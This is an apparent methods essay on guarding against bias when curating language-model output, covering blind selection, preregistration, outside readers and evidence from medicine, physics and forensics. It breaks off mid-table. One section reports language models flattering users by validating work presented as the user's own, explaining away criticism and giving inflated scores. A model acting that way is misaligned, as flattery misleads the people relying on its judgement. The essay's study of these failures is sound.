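Köbis and Mossink's poetry experiment is now mostly of historical interest. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. They either agreed on the best of the model's attempts at each poem or drew one at random. They asked 185 people to pick the human-written poem in each of ten pairs.

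People averaged 5.37 correct answers when the researchers had picked the model's poems and 6.55 when the poems were drawn at random. Guessing would give five. The difference between the groups was too large to put down to chance. In a separate group of 384 people, picking also made the model's poems slightly more popular. Readers preferred the human poem in 6.23 of ten pairs on average when the researchers had picked the model's poem, and in 6.69 when they hadn't.

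These effect sizes are for GPT-2, and later models seem to need much less help. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4, now an old model itself, to write Hebrew poetry. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged three of its poems and three by well-known poets. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's as human, so they were close to guessing.

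This wasn't a clean test of unselected output. Tohar and colleagues had criticised the model's drafts for months, and they chose among its 30 final poems to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, though not to pick the best ones. They also cite a 2024 paper by Porter and Machery, which reports that readers couldn't tell AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably.

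Curators therefore probably sacrifice less quality by selecting at random or letting a third party choose than they did in 2020, because an average passage from a recent model is more likely to read well. None of these experiments tested whether an average passage also contains a good idea.

### Blinded assessors in medicine

Medicine has the most evidence on blinding, and its two most relevant studies appear to disagree. In a clinical trial, a blinded assessor doesn't know which treatment each patient received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Most outcomes left room for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

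They compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment by the odds without it. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors, which exaggerated the benefit by 36%. The 95% interval was wide, from 4% to 57%. Suppose blinded assessors count 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls. With a 36% exaggeration, the count for treated patients would fall to about 30, doubling the apparent benefit from 10 fewer failures to 20.

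Few judgements caused this difference. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors were more generous to both groups, but especially to treated patients. They recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups.

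A curator's count can be just as sensitive. Under the sample plan for a confirmatory session, 18 supporting passages out of 60 count in favour of the claim, while 17 leave it open, so one generous reading can change the result. The 78% figure also shows that a curator and a colleague can agree about most passages while the curator's few extra passages all favour the same side.

Hróbjartsson also took part in the second study, MetaBLIND. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials on the same question. The meta-analyses included 1,153 trials in total. For subjective outcomes, the average ratio of estimated effects between trials with unblinded and blinded assessors was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), so the study found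 no exaggeration on average. It also found no clear effect of blinding patients or healthcare providers.

There are several ways in which both results could be right:

- Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors within the same trial, so little else differed. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which also differ in their patients, treatment and general quality. If unblinded trials tend to be the ones run under everyday conditions, where treatments often work less well, this could cancel out the exaggeration.
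- Some trials in MetaBLIND were probably in the wrong group. Assessors may have worked out the treatments during a trial described as blinded, and Moustgaard and colleagues counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded. Mistakes of this sort usually make two groups look more alike.
- The 21 trials were unusual. Few trials use both kinds of assessor, and 15 of these tested surgery or another procedure. MetaBLIND, for its part, left out any question on which every trial was blinded, which may be where blinding matters most.
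- Assessors don't always hope that the new treatment works. In one of the 21 trials, which compared a new pill with the established drip, the unblinded assessors probably favoured the drip. Averaging over many trials hides biases that run in opposite directions.

Chance may also explain part of the gap. The two intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a true average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would be compatible with both studies. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) still described the evidence as inconsistent in *The impact of blinding on trial results*.

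The comparison within trials is the better evidence that knowing the treatment can distort a judgement, but MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that the distortion is usually as large as a third. A curator's situation looks more like the 21 trials, because the judgements are subjective and the curator cares about the answer. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) lists both conditions, along with a poorly defined variable, among those that make observations prone to bias. "Supports my thesis" is often poorly defined too.

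### Studies of animals and plants

Research outside medicine agrees with the 21 trials, though its designs are weaker. In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) matched blind experiments in evolutionary biology with similar ones that weren't blind. They extracted the effects without knowing which experiments were blind. In 83 usable pairs, the unblinded experiment had the larger effect 63% of the time, and its effects were about 27% larger on average.

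Holman and colleagues also used software to search thousands of papers for the same pattern. Papers that didn't mention blinding reported a higher share of statistically significant results, but the exact p-values did not detectably differ. They acknowledge that none of this proves causation. For instance, the blind experiments in their pairs tended to be larger, which may mean that more careful researchers ran them.

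They describe an older experiment that does address causation. Students who believed their rats came from a line bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than students who believed the opposite, although both groups had ordinary rats assigned at random. The students' expectations alone made the difference, which is a good reason to hide both the labels and the hoped-for result from a selector.

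### Blind analysis in physics

Particle physicists worry that researchers stop looking for mistakes once they get the result they expect. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists whose result disagrees with accepted theory usually find and fix bugs until it agrees, then stop, although other bugs may remain. Some published measurements agree with one another and with theory more closely than their stated errors should allow.

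Blind analysis guards against self-confirmation by hiding the answer until the work is complete. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, the physicist Dunnington did this in an early measurement of the electron. He asked his machinist to choose an angle of around 340 degrees for part of the apparatus, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Without the exact angle, he couldn't calculate his result or adjust the analysis to improve it.

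*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes a group that said it had discovered free quarks. Luis Alvarez noticed that the group had corrected its raw data and decided which experimental runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. One anecdote can't establish how common the problem is, but choosing which runs to accept is much like choosing which continuations to keep.

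MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, want other sciences to adopt blind analysis. In a passage that Christensen quotes, they define it as making every analytical decision and debugging every program before anyone sees the relevant results. Golub thinks physicists don't need it. He points out that large shifts in measured values have coincided with better techniques, so the shifts may not reflect bias. He also argues that blinding makes it harder to find errors and follow up surprises.

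Golub's example is a team looking for a particle decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that the decay was extremely rare, so the team concentrated on removing background noise. After hearing that another laboratory had seen a signal about a hundred times stronger than the earlier experiment's limit, a team member changed the set-up and at once found the signal, which "could have been seen on the first day". Golub presents this as a drawback of blinding, though the team's expectation seems to have misled it. MacCoun and Perlmutter make nearly the opposite claim, that blinding helps researchers' creativity by exposing them to unexpected patterns.

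Shuffling the pool can make curators read passages they would have skipped, but a strict criterion can make them pass over a strange and interesting one. Choosers can flag such passages separately for the curator to take into an exploratory session.

The physicists' worry about when to stop looking for errors applies to curators more directly than their method does. A curator who searches every opposing passage for flaws but accepts supporting passages on a first reading will end up with a flawed set of supporting passages. One remedy is to criticize each passage for two minutes, in shuffled order, before counting how many fall on each side.

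### What the selector doesn't know

A third-party selector lacks the curator's knowledge of what the text is for. A curator may keep a plain paragraph because it fills a gap in an argument they have been considering for months, or because its third sentence suggests an experiment. A selector who sees only eight paragraphs and a criterion will probably choose the best written, and after ten such choices the text may be fluent but useless for the curator's purpose.

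Having someone else choose also takes up their time. Reading eight continuations at each of ten steps takes about 40 minutes, plus delays if the selector isn't sitting beside the curator. This is rarely worth it in an exploratory session.

When the choice does matter, a written brief can give the person choosing some of the context they lack. It can state the purpose without revealing which result the curator hopes for, for example, "We want reasons why research groups are slow to drop mistaken results, specific enough to check against a group's records." The curator can also ask for help only at the steps that matter, such as the one that first commits the text to an explanation.

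Another compromise is for the selector to shortlist three of the eight continuations and the curator to pick one of them. The curator still decides what suits the text but is less able to steer it toward the claim. If 30% of the continuations at each step lean toward the claim, as in the earlier example, and the shortlist doesn't favour either side, the curator's chance of finding a leaning continuation at all ten steps falls from 55% to 1.5%.

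No one appears to have tested whether a text chosen in this way leads to better ideas or better-founded beliefs.

### Recognition, leaks and overruled choices

Blind selection fails when curators recognise the passages, which they usually will if they watched the model generate them. The marks from step 4 show how much recognition affects the result. Suppose the curator who chose 16 supporting passages from 20 pairs had recognised something in 8 pairs and chose the supporting passage in all of them. In the other 12 pairs, the curator chose the supporting passage 8 times, and chance alone would produce at least that many 19% of the time. The apparent preference may have come mostly from memory. Generating passages that nobody sees until the blind reading avoids the problem.

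With third-party selection, the bigger risk is that the selector learns which result the curator hopes for. The selector might infer it from the brief, an uneven pool or an earlier conversation. Before opening the key, the curator can ask the selector which result they think the curator wants, and why. A correct guess alone is weak evidence, because a guess between two sides will be right half the time by luck. The explanation is more useful. If the selector mentions a phrase in the brief, the curator can rewrite it and find a new selector.

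A curator can also undo the procedure by overruling the choices once the sources are known. There will often be a plausible reason, such as that the selector misunderstood the question. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule that physicists change nothing after unblinding unless people would think them stupid not to. Its example of an exception is a dark matter search in which every candidate turned up at midnight on the first Saturday of the month.

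Golub quotes an account of a group at Irvine that measured gravity without knowing the exact mass of one of its weights. The group improved its analysis after learning the mass but still published the earlier result. Golub finds it absurd to publish a result that the group knew how to improve. A curator can avoid that objection by reporting both the selector's choices and the corrected ones, with a reason for each change.

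Counting how many changes favour the claim is also useful. If a curator overrules five choices and every change favours the claim, that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Replacing a selector has the same effect as overruling them. A curator who asks a third colleague to choose because the first two preferred the wrong passages is rerolling the selection, much as they might reroll the model's output.

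## Giving the idea to a colleague who saw none of the generation

However carefully the passages were chosen, the curator has spent hours on the resulting idea and probably likes it. The fifth safeguard is to give the idea to a colleague who has seen neither the prompts nor any of the continuations.

Researchers regularly show each other ideas, but it often achieves little. A colleague will usually call an idea interesting if they read three polished pages, hear how excited the curator is and have ten minutes to respond.

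### What to send and what to ask

The curator closes the tree and writes the idea down from memory, in about 200 words and without any generated sentences. A colleague who reads generated sentences may respond to the prose instead of the idea. In blinded expert review, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI-written research proposals came closest to published human work in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success.

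Writing the idea down from memory also tests it. If it turns out to be commonplace without the model's phrasing, the curator can skip showing it to the colleague. People who have read a passage many times tend to repeat parts of it without noticing, so a program can search the new version for any run of six words that also appears in the tree.

Next, the curator pairs the idea with a rival. In the loyalty example, the idea is that small research groups keep mistaken results mainly because dropping them would hurt a colleague, and the rival is that they do so mainly because of the money already spent. The two statements should match in length and detail, appear in random order and not reveal which one the curator prefers. Pairing them also makes it easier for the reader to be honest, since they can prefer one of two ideas without rejecting a colleague's work.

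The curator leaves out their own confidence, how long they have worked on the idea and who else liked it. Tone of voice can reveal the same things, so the first exchange should be in writing. The reader answers four questions before any conversation:

1. What does each explanation claim, in one sentence?
2. What is the strongest objection to each?
3. What could we observe that would make you give each one up?
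4. Which explains more cases, and how sure are you, from 50% to 100%?

The third answer is often the most useful. A reader might point out that if loyalty is the main reason, a group should often drop a mistaken result soon after the colleague who produced it leaves, whereas the departure should make no difference if the main reason is money already spent. Someone could check this in the histories of real groups without relying on anyone's opinion of the idea.

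### Whether to mention the model

A colleague who knows that a model was involved can look for its typical faults, such as invented references. They may also want to know before deciding how much time to give the idea, and could feel deceived if they find out later. Some communities have rules about model use. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) points readers to LessWrong's list of rejected posts, where heavy reliance on a language model is one of the stated grounds for rejection.

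The argument for not telling the colleague that the idea came from a language model is that they may judge it by its source. If they scorn the use of these models, they may reject a sound idea, and if they are enthusiastic about it, they may be too lenient with a weak one. Eggsyntax describes people on Twitter and Reddit mocking the use of language models in science, and replies that an idea's validity depends on its content and its fit with the world, however someone came up with it.

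A colleague may not be able to tell from the text whether a language model helped produce the idea. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, had language models guess whether student teams had written their research proposals with AI help. The best models were right about two thirds of the time, where chance would be half. The study didn't test human readers. AI help should be even harder to detect when the curator restates the idea in their own words.

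The best compromise is probably to tell the reader where both ideas came from after they have answered in writing. The curator says at the start that this explanation will follow. Once the answers are in, the curator describes the session, offers the saved tree, and asks whether the reader's answers have changed. Keeping both sets of answers shows how much the label affected the reader's judgement. Forensic scientists have proposed a similar procedure called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner records a judgement of the evidence before learning facts that could sway it.

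Giving the idea to a colleague who saw none of the generation only works if the curator has already checked every factual claim that came from the model. If they haven't, the colleague needs to know which claims are unchecked. If the colleague asks whether a model was involved, the curator should say yes.

### Whom to ask

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, studied 339 professionals in the circus arts. Creators and managers predicted how well new acts would do with audiences, and Berg compared the predictions with the responses of 13,248 audience members. Creators overrated their own acts, but they judged other creators' new acts more accurately than managers did. A laboratory experiment suggested that creators have this advantage because they both produce and evaluate ideas, while managers mostly evaluate them.

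So a curator should probably ask a peer who works on similar problems before asking a supervisor, editor or funder. If Berg's explanation is right, having the reader write down their own answer to the question before opening the two statements may also help.

In Berg's study, creators lost their advantage over managers if their own weak ideas had succeeded before. A colleague whose last speculative essay succeeded despite its flaws may therefore be a poor choice.

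Whether a circus act succeeds depends largely on how its audience responds, but a claim about research groups can be popular and false. The study is therefore better evidence of who can spot a promising idea than of who can tell whether it is true.

### Second examiners who know the first verdict

Forensic science has direct evidence on what happens when a second expert knows the first one's conclusion. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators, and an examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners confirmed the match, knowing a colleague had already made it, and so did an independent expert appointed by the court. All four were wrong, and Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody, the Spanish police having matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

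In his 2004 report for the FBI on the error, Robert Stacey noted that the first examiner was a respected supervisor and that nobody expected a verifier to disagree. In a 2006 review, the US Justice Department's Inspector General also pointed to the unusual similarity of the two men's prints. A verifier who knew nothing of the first verdict might therefore have made the same mistake.

The Spanish police also knew the FBI's conclusion, yet in April, before they had another suspect, they reported that Mayfield's print did not match. They worked for a different organisation and did not have to defer to the first examiner. This gives curators a reason to look for a reader outside their own group.

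In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match years before. The examiners didn't recognise the prints and believed they were the ones from the Mayfield error. Three now reported that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the match. The sample is tiny, and examiners sometimes contradict their earlier judgements without any prompting.

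Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested verification by telling some examiners what an earlier examiner had supposedly concluded. Experts who heard this made fewer definite judgements and fewer errors than those who heard nothing. Novices given the same information tended to make mistakes by following it.

An outside reader is probably more like the novices than the fingerprint examiners, because someone reading a speculative idea has neither the examiners' trained method nor a physical object to compare. Withholding the curator's verdict also has no downside, so the mixed evidence is enough to recommend it.

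Independent checking catches errors. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) had 169 examiners judge prints whose true source the researchers knew. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people. When an examiner made this mistake, no other examiner who saw the same pair repeated it.

### Bringing in someone who did not make the decision

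A curator who has built on an idea for weeks also has a stake in it. In Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, business students allocated research money between two divisions of a company, learned how the chosen division had done, and then allocated more. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division the most, about $13 million of a possible $20 million. Those who took over after someone else's failed choice gave it about $9 million.

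Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Escalation at the credit window*, which followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks that replaced senior managers later set aside more for bad loans and wrote more of them off.

A colleague who saw none of the generation can have a self-serving reason to reject the idea. Finding a fatal flaw makes the colleague look clever, and nobody will hold them responsible for rejecting a good idea. New managers have a similar reason to write off loans, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors and look better the following year. Researchers can limit the effect of this motive by asking the colleague for both an objection and a test that could refute the idea, because an objection that no observation could test is easy to make and hard to use.

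A colleague who suggests an improvement and sees the curator adopt it has a stake in the idea, so the revised version needs a new reader.

### How often expert readers agree

A single reader's verdict is less reliable than it feels. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs to discuss it. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

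Discussion alone did not help. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those in the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher reported strong confidence after discussing. To build a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which such a researcher had scored one at least two points out of five higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

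The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases. A curator's idea and a well-chosen rival will often be more similar, and in those cases 53% may be the better estimate.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. Suppose one of two ideas really is better, and each reader picks it with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Two readers then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

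An agreement of 53% corresponds to a *q* of 62%, and 77% corresponds to 87%. Following the majority of three readers would raise 62% to 68%, and following the majority of five would raise it to 72%. These gains are small for the amount of colleagues' time they take, and they shrink if the readers make the same mistakes.

The recorded discussions are more useful to a curator than the agreement rates, because they show why the researchers disagreed. The last column below suggests what a curator might do in each case.

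| Reason for disagreement | Share | What the curator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% | Ask what observation would settle it |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Ask which idea is true, and separately which is worth pursuing |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% | Have the reader restate the idea first |
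| One person did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Ask which related work the reader knows |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Rewrite it and find a new reader |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% | State what the idea is meant to explain |
| Other | 19% | |

More than a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or an unclear task. A curator can fix much of that by comparing the reader's one-sentence restatement with the intended idea.

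Human reviewers agreed more in Chen and colleagues' study. An individual reviewer's top choice matched the panel's 70% of the time. But the panel's average ranking apparently included the reviewer's own, and each question had only three or four proposals, so this figure probably overstates their agreement.

### A fresh model conversation as a substitute

When colleagues are busy, a researcher can instead start a new conversation with a language model, which takes a minute. Eggsyntax recommends this to people who believe they have made a scientific breakthrough with a model's help. The advice is to use a leading model they have not discussed the idea with, ideally through a new account, or otherwise with memory and personalisation switched off. They first decide how much weight they will give the answer, then attach a description of the project and paste in a prompt that eggsyntax supplies.

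In the prompt, the researcher asks for a critical analysis of whether the project is valid and novel and whether its mathematics is correct. The researcher notes that people do real research with language models and that some people fool themselves, and asks which this is. The model has to consider several hypotheses, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the author. The researcher never reveals that they are the author, because models often validate work that users present as their own.

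Eggsyntax also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original model, which may explain the criticism away. The new model could do the same in a long conversation, once the user's wishes become clear.

This check is the first step. The second, which Eggsyntax calls more important, is to state a testable hypothesis, preregister its predictions, and run the experiment. The third is to write the shortest and clearest version possible and ask people for feedback.

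Nobody appears to have systematically measured whether the check works. Commenters tried it informally, with mixed results. One submitted a deliberately crank-like essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment came closest to the commenter's own. Another tested a long text that the commenter called AI slop. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays, although a different prompt got it classed as crank work. Eggsyntax, who tried the prompt on further cases, planned to stop recommending Gemini because it still flattered too readily with this prompt.

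A fresh conversation removes one source of bias, the long exchange that revealed what the user hopes for. The result still depends on the model's own judgement, which newer studies have measured.

#### An AI judge that preferred AI-assisted work

Chen and colleagues had 35 student teams write one-page research proposals, 18 with AI help and 17 without. Each team revised its proposal a week later, which gave 70 in all. Human reviewers and four language models scored them from 1 to 5.

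The human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher for overall quality, which was not a significant difference (95% interval −0.31 to 0.40). GPT-4.1 gave them an average of 3.94 and the other proposals 3.76, a difference of 0.18 (interval 0.03 to 0.35). The human and GPT-4.1 scores differed most on how broadly the ideas would apply, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and the humans scored them 0.16 points lower.

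This is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. Teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may simply have preferred some of the questions. The comparison also counts a team's two versions as separate proposals, which overstates its precision. For overall quality, the gap between GPT-4.1's preference and the humans' could be due to chance, though it was clearer when Chen and colleagues pooled all six ratings.

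The score levels may matter more to someone using a fresh conversation. GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of 4 or more to 60 of the 70 proposals, while the human average reached 4 for only 17. Averages reach high values less often than single scores, which explains part of the difference. Even so, an author learns almost nothing from a verdict that 86% of student proposals receive. Models also differ in severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.83 points below the human panel on average, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.34 above it, so a curator could get a more favorable verdict by switching models.

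#### Models choosing between safety proposals

Comparing two ideas avoids the problem of generous scores, and *TASTE* tests how well models do this. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

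A fair reading of the below-chance score is that general progress in AI had not yet brought clear progress on this task. The score doesn't mean that a curator should do the opposite of what the model recommends. A model that guessed would score under 45% on 92 independent pairs about one time in six, and these pairs aren't fully independent, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten of them.

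The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four to discuss it. The models also worked under tight limits, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The answers counted as correct were one confident researcher's preferences, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

Asking several models is less of a safeguard than it seems. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models 80 choices between possible next steps for 19 machine learning papers. When models disagreed with the human authors' choices, they often disagreed in the same direction. Agreement among three models may therefore be little more informative than one model's opinion, and the model that generated the idea may share that opinion.

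#### Getting something useful from it

If the curator still wants a model's preference, they should run the comparison twice, with the ideas in opposite orders. In *TASTE*, reversing the order moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Leaving out the question that prompted the ideas may also help, because models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question. Removing the question improved their results by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

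Eggsyntax's advice to decide beforehand how much weight to give the model's answer is sound, and *TASTE* suggests how small that weight should be. Taking the best model's 60% at face value, a curator who gave two ideas even odds should give 60% to the one the model picks. One commenter objected to fixing the weight and preferred to engage with the model's arguments. Eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled find it easy to dismiss an answer they didn't want.

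The two approaches are compatible if the curator treats the verdict and the objections separately. The curator gives the verdict its small, fixed weight, but gives an objection such as "this was tried in 2019 and failed" no weight until they have looked it up. After that, the objection's source no longer matters. Adas and colleagues found that models will argue against almost anything on request, so a model's objection is by itself very little evidence against an idea.

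### Polite, like-minded and busy readers

Politeness mainly makes praise less informative. Suppose a kind colleague approves of 90% of good ideas and 60% of bad ones. If the curator was 50% confident that the idea was good, approval should raise that confidence only to 60%, but disapproval should lower it to 20%. Curators tend instead to count the praise and explain away the one lukewarm reply. A reply that contains only compliments and comments on wording is best treated as no reply. The curator can follow up by asking, "If this turns out to be wrong, what will the reason have been?"

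Colleagues can also share the assumption that misled the curator. Two people trained in the same research group may both take it for granted that small groups are slow to correct mistakes, and discuss why without asking whether it is true. A reader from a neighbouring field is more likely to question the assumption, but also more likely to miss relevant earlier work. If two readers are available, a close colleague and someone from a neighbouring field are probably better than two close colleagues.

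Shared assumptions can also lead colleagues to reject a good idea. Curators may use a base model specifically to reach ideas that people in the field would never consider, but *IdeaTaste* found that the AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst in expert review. This suggests that people had mostly passed over those ideas for good reason. However, the judges were experts from the same fields, so the result can't rule out a shared blind spot. A curator who believes the readers are prejudiced can instead run a test that could refute the idea.

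Willing experts are the scarcest resource in the procedure. Eggsyntax says scientists are receiving an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs, and advises keeping the request short and plain, without claims of importance. Reading two 200-word statements and answering four questions takes perhaps 20 minutes, and the curator can offer to read something in return.

Each colleague can come to the idea fresh only once. Curators often lose their best readers early by pasting exciting passages into a group chat during the session. Anyone who saw those passages can still help with the idea, but not as an outside reader. It makes sense to choose one or two people before the session starts and tell them nothing about it.

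A curator whose colleague dislikes the idea may be tempted to find a more sympathetic reader. If the curator asks five people and mentions only the two who liked the idea, they have selected among readers just as they selected among continuations. The remedy is to name the readers in advance and report every reply, including "I didn't have time to read this".

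## Combining the safeguards and checking that they were followed

An outside reader can tell the curator that an idea is weak, but can't know whether it was the only idea the curator tried or the best of forty. Someone has to open the saved tree to find out. Most of the other safeguards have a similar gap that another safeguard fills.

### How the safeguards depend on one another

To check whether a curator followed a plan, readers need both the plan and a record of what the curator did. Without the plan, a reader with all 10,000 pages of a tree can't tell which passages the curator meant to count, and the curator can later pick out a stretch that looks like a test. *It's Ariely time* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment whose results section reads like a success, but comparing that section with the plan shows that the supposedly successful results did not follow it. The plan was too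 vague to be of much use, but it made the comparison possible.

Opposing prompts and blind selection also do little without each other. A curator who draws 40 passages for a claim and 40 against it, then picks ten knowing which are which, can take all ten from the side they like. Blind selection from a single leading prompt also helps little. If 34 of its 40 passages blame loyalty, ten picked blind will usually include eight or nine that do.

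A plan fixes the wording of a prompt but doesn't make it neutral, so the curator also needs opposing and neutral prompts. The plan has to fix the wording of those prompts too, because otherwise the curator can keep rewriting the opposing one until it produces weak passages.

A strict plan and blind selection overlap, since both stop the curator from choosing by result. Hiding the labels would add nothing if the plan's rule were explicit enough for a program to apply, but rules for sorting prose rarely are. A third-party selector and an outside reader also overlap, because both have less stake in the idea than the curator. But the selector reads the passages and the outside reader must not, so one person can't do both jobs. A curator with only one willing colleague should probably make them the selector if the claim is about what a model writes, and the reader if it is about anything else.

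### Plans and blinding compared across 120 teams

The best comparison of two such practices comes from data analysis. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers, 2023), 120 teams answered the same two questions about religion and well-being from the same data. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis. The other 59 used analysis blinding, developing their analysis on an altered copy of the data before receiving the real data.

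The blinded teams deviated from their plans less often than the preregistered teams. The Bayes factor was 71, so the data were about 71 times as likely if blinding reduces deviations as if it doesn't. *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, a synopsis of the project, puts the chance of deviating at 20% with blinding and 38% with preregistration. Of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding data, 10 had preregistered. That makes sense, because it is hard to write exclusion rules for data one has never seen. The two methods took about equally long.

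The teams reported these deviations themselves, and deviating less does not necessarily make a team's conclusions more accurate. On the first question, nearly every team found that religious people report higher well-being, which left little room for either method to change the answer. The experiment had no group that used both methods and none that used neither, so it can't show what combining them adds.

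There is still a good argument for combining the safeguards. When something unexpected turns up, a researcher with only a plan must either follow a plan that no longer fits or change it while knowing the result. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that strictly following a faulty plan can lead to invalid conclusions. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, had this problem when they repeated other researchers' studies under plans approved beforehand. The original authors raised concerns about data quality and coding errors after seeing the results, when neither side could weigh them impartially. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest showing the original authors a shuffled version of the data first, so that they can object without knowing whether the objection helps them.

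*A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* combines preregistration with blinded analysis. While working on blinded data, the analyst departed slightly from the registered plan to fix an inconsistency in it. The researchers still treat the result as confirmatory, which is reasonable because the analyst couldn't see in which direction the change would move the result. They found a typo in the code only after lifting the blind, so they had to rely on that correction being unambiguous.

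A curator could do something similar after the planned run. A colleague would take 20 of the new passages and delete the sentences that name the main reason. If the curator then saw that some passages were lists or broke off halfway, they could amend the rule for unusable output before anyone counted the results.

### An invented session

The following session is invented. It continues the loyalty example and assumes that people read about two passages a minute.

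| Step | Passages generated | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher explores from one prompt, choosing freely | 120 | 12 kept, of which 11 blame loyalty | 2 |
| The researcher reads 30 random rejects | 0 | 6 argue well for another reason; the researcher had guessed 3 | 0.5 |
| The researcher writes a plan and three prompts, and pilots them on a different question | 15 | 1 prompt reworded | 2 |
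| A program runs the plan, with 60 continuations per prompt | 180 | All saved, no rerolls | 0.5 |
| A colleague sorts the shuffled passages without labels | 0 | Loyalty is the main reason in 49 after the loyalty opening, 6 after the money opening and 14 after the neutral one | 1.5 |
| The researcher sorts the same passages, also without labels | 0 | 52, 7 and 19 | 1.5 |
| The colleague picks the ten passages that would be easiest to check | 0 | 4 of the 10 blame loyalty | 0.5 |
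| An outside reader compares two 200-word statements | 0 | Prefers money, 60% sure | 1.5 |

The whole thing takes ten hours, of which three and a half are other people's, and produces 315 passages.

The exploratory session has twelve steps of eight continuations, plus three rerolled batches. By the end, the researcher has a persuasive page about loyalty and feels fairly sure of it. Under the plan, the earlier cut-offs, 18 for the claim and 6 against, then apply to the 60 neutral continuations, and the colleague's count decides.

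The colleague's count of 14 leaves the claim unsettled, whereas the researcher's 19 would have supported it. They disagreed about 11 of the 180 passages, and in 10 of those only the researcher saw loyalty as the main reason. If both were equally inclined to see it, 10 or more of the 11 disagreements would go in that direction about 0.6% of the time. The researcher hadn't seen the labels either, so hiding them wasn't enough, and the passages also had to be judged by someone who didn't know the hoped-for result.

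The outside reader, a sociologist in another department, asks how anyone knows that small groups are slow to drop mistakes. The researcher has no answer. After seeing the tree, the reader keeps the same verdict.

The researcher can now report this:

> In a run we planned beforehand, 14 of 60 continuations of a neutral opening gave loyalty as the main reason (23%, 95% interval 14% to 35%). Someone who did not know what we hoped to find did the counting. We had set 18 as the minimum to support the claim, so it remains unsettled. The count was 49 of 60 when the opening gave loyalty as the reason and 6 of 60 when it gave money. One outside reader preferred the money explanation and questioned whether small groups are slow at all.

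This is a modest result for ten hours of work, and it concerns only what one model writes. But a researcher who had stopped after the exploratory session might have told people that the model repeatedly wrote about loyalty.

### Leaving one safeguard out

The same invented session supports a weaker statement when any one of the five is missing.

| Left out | Effect on the session | What the researcher can still say |
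|---|---|---|
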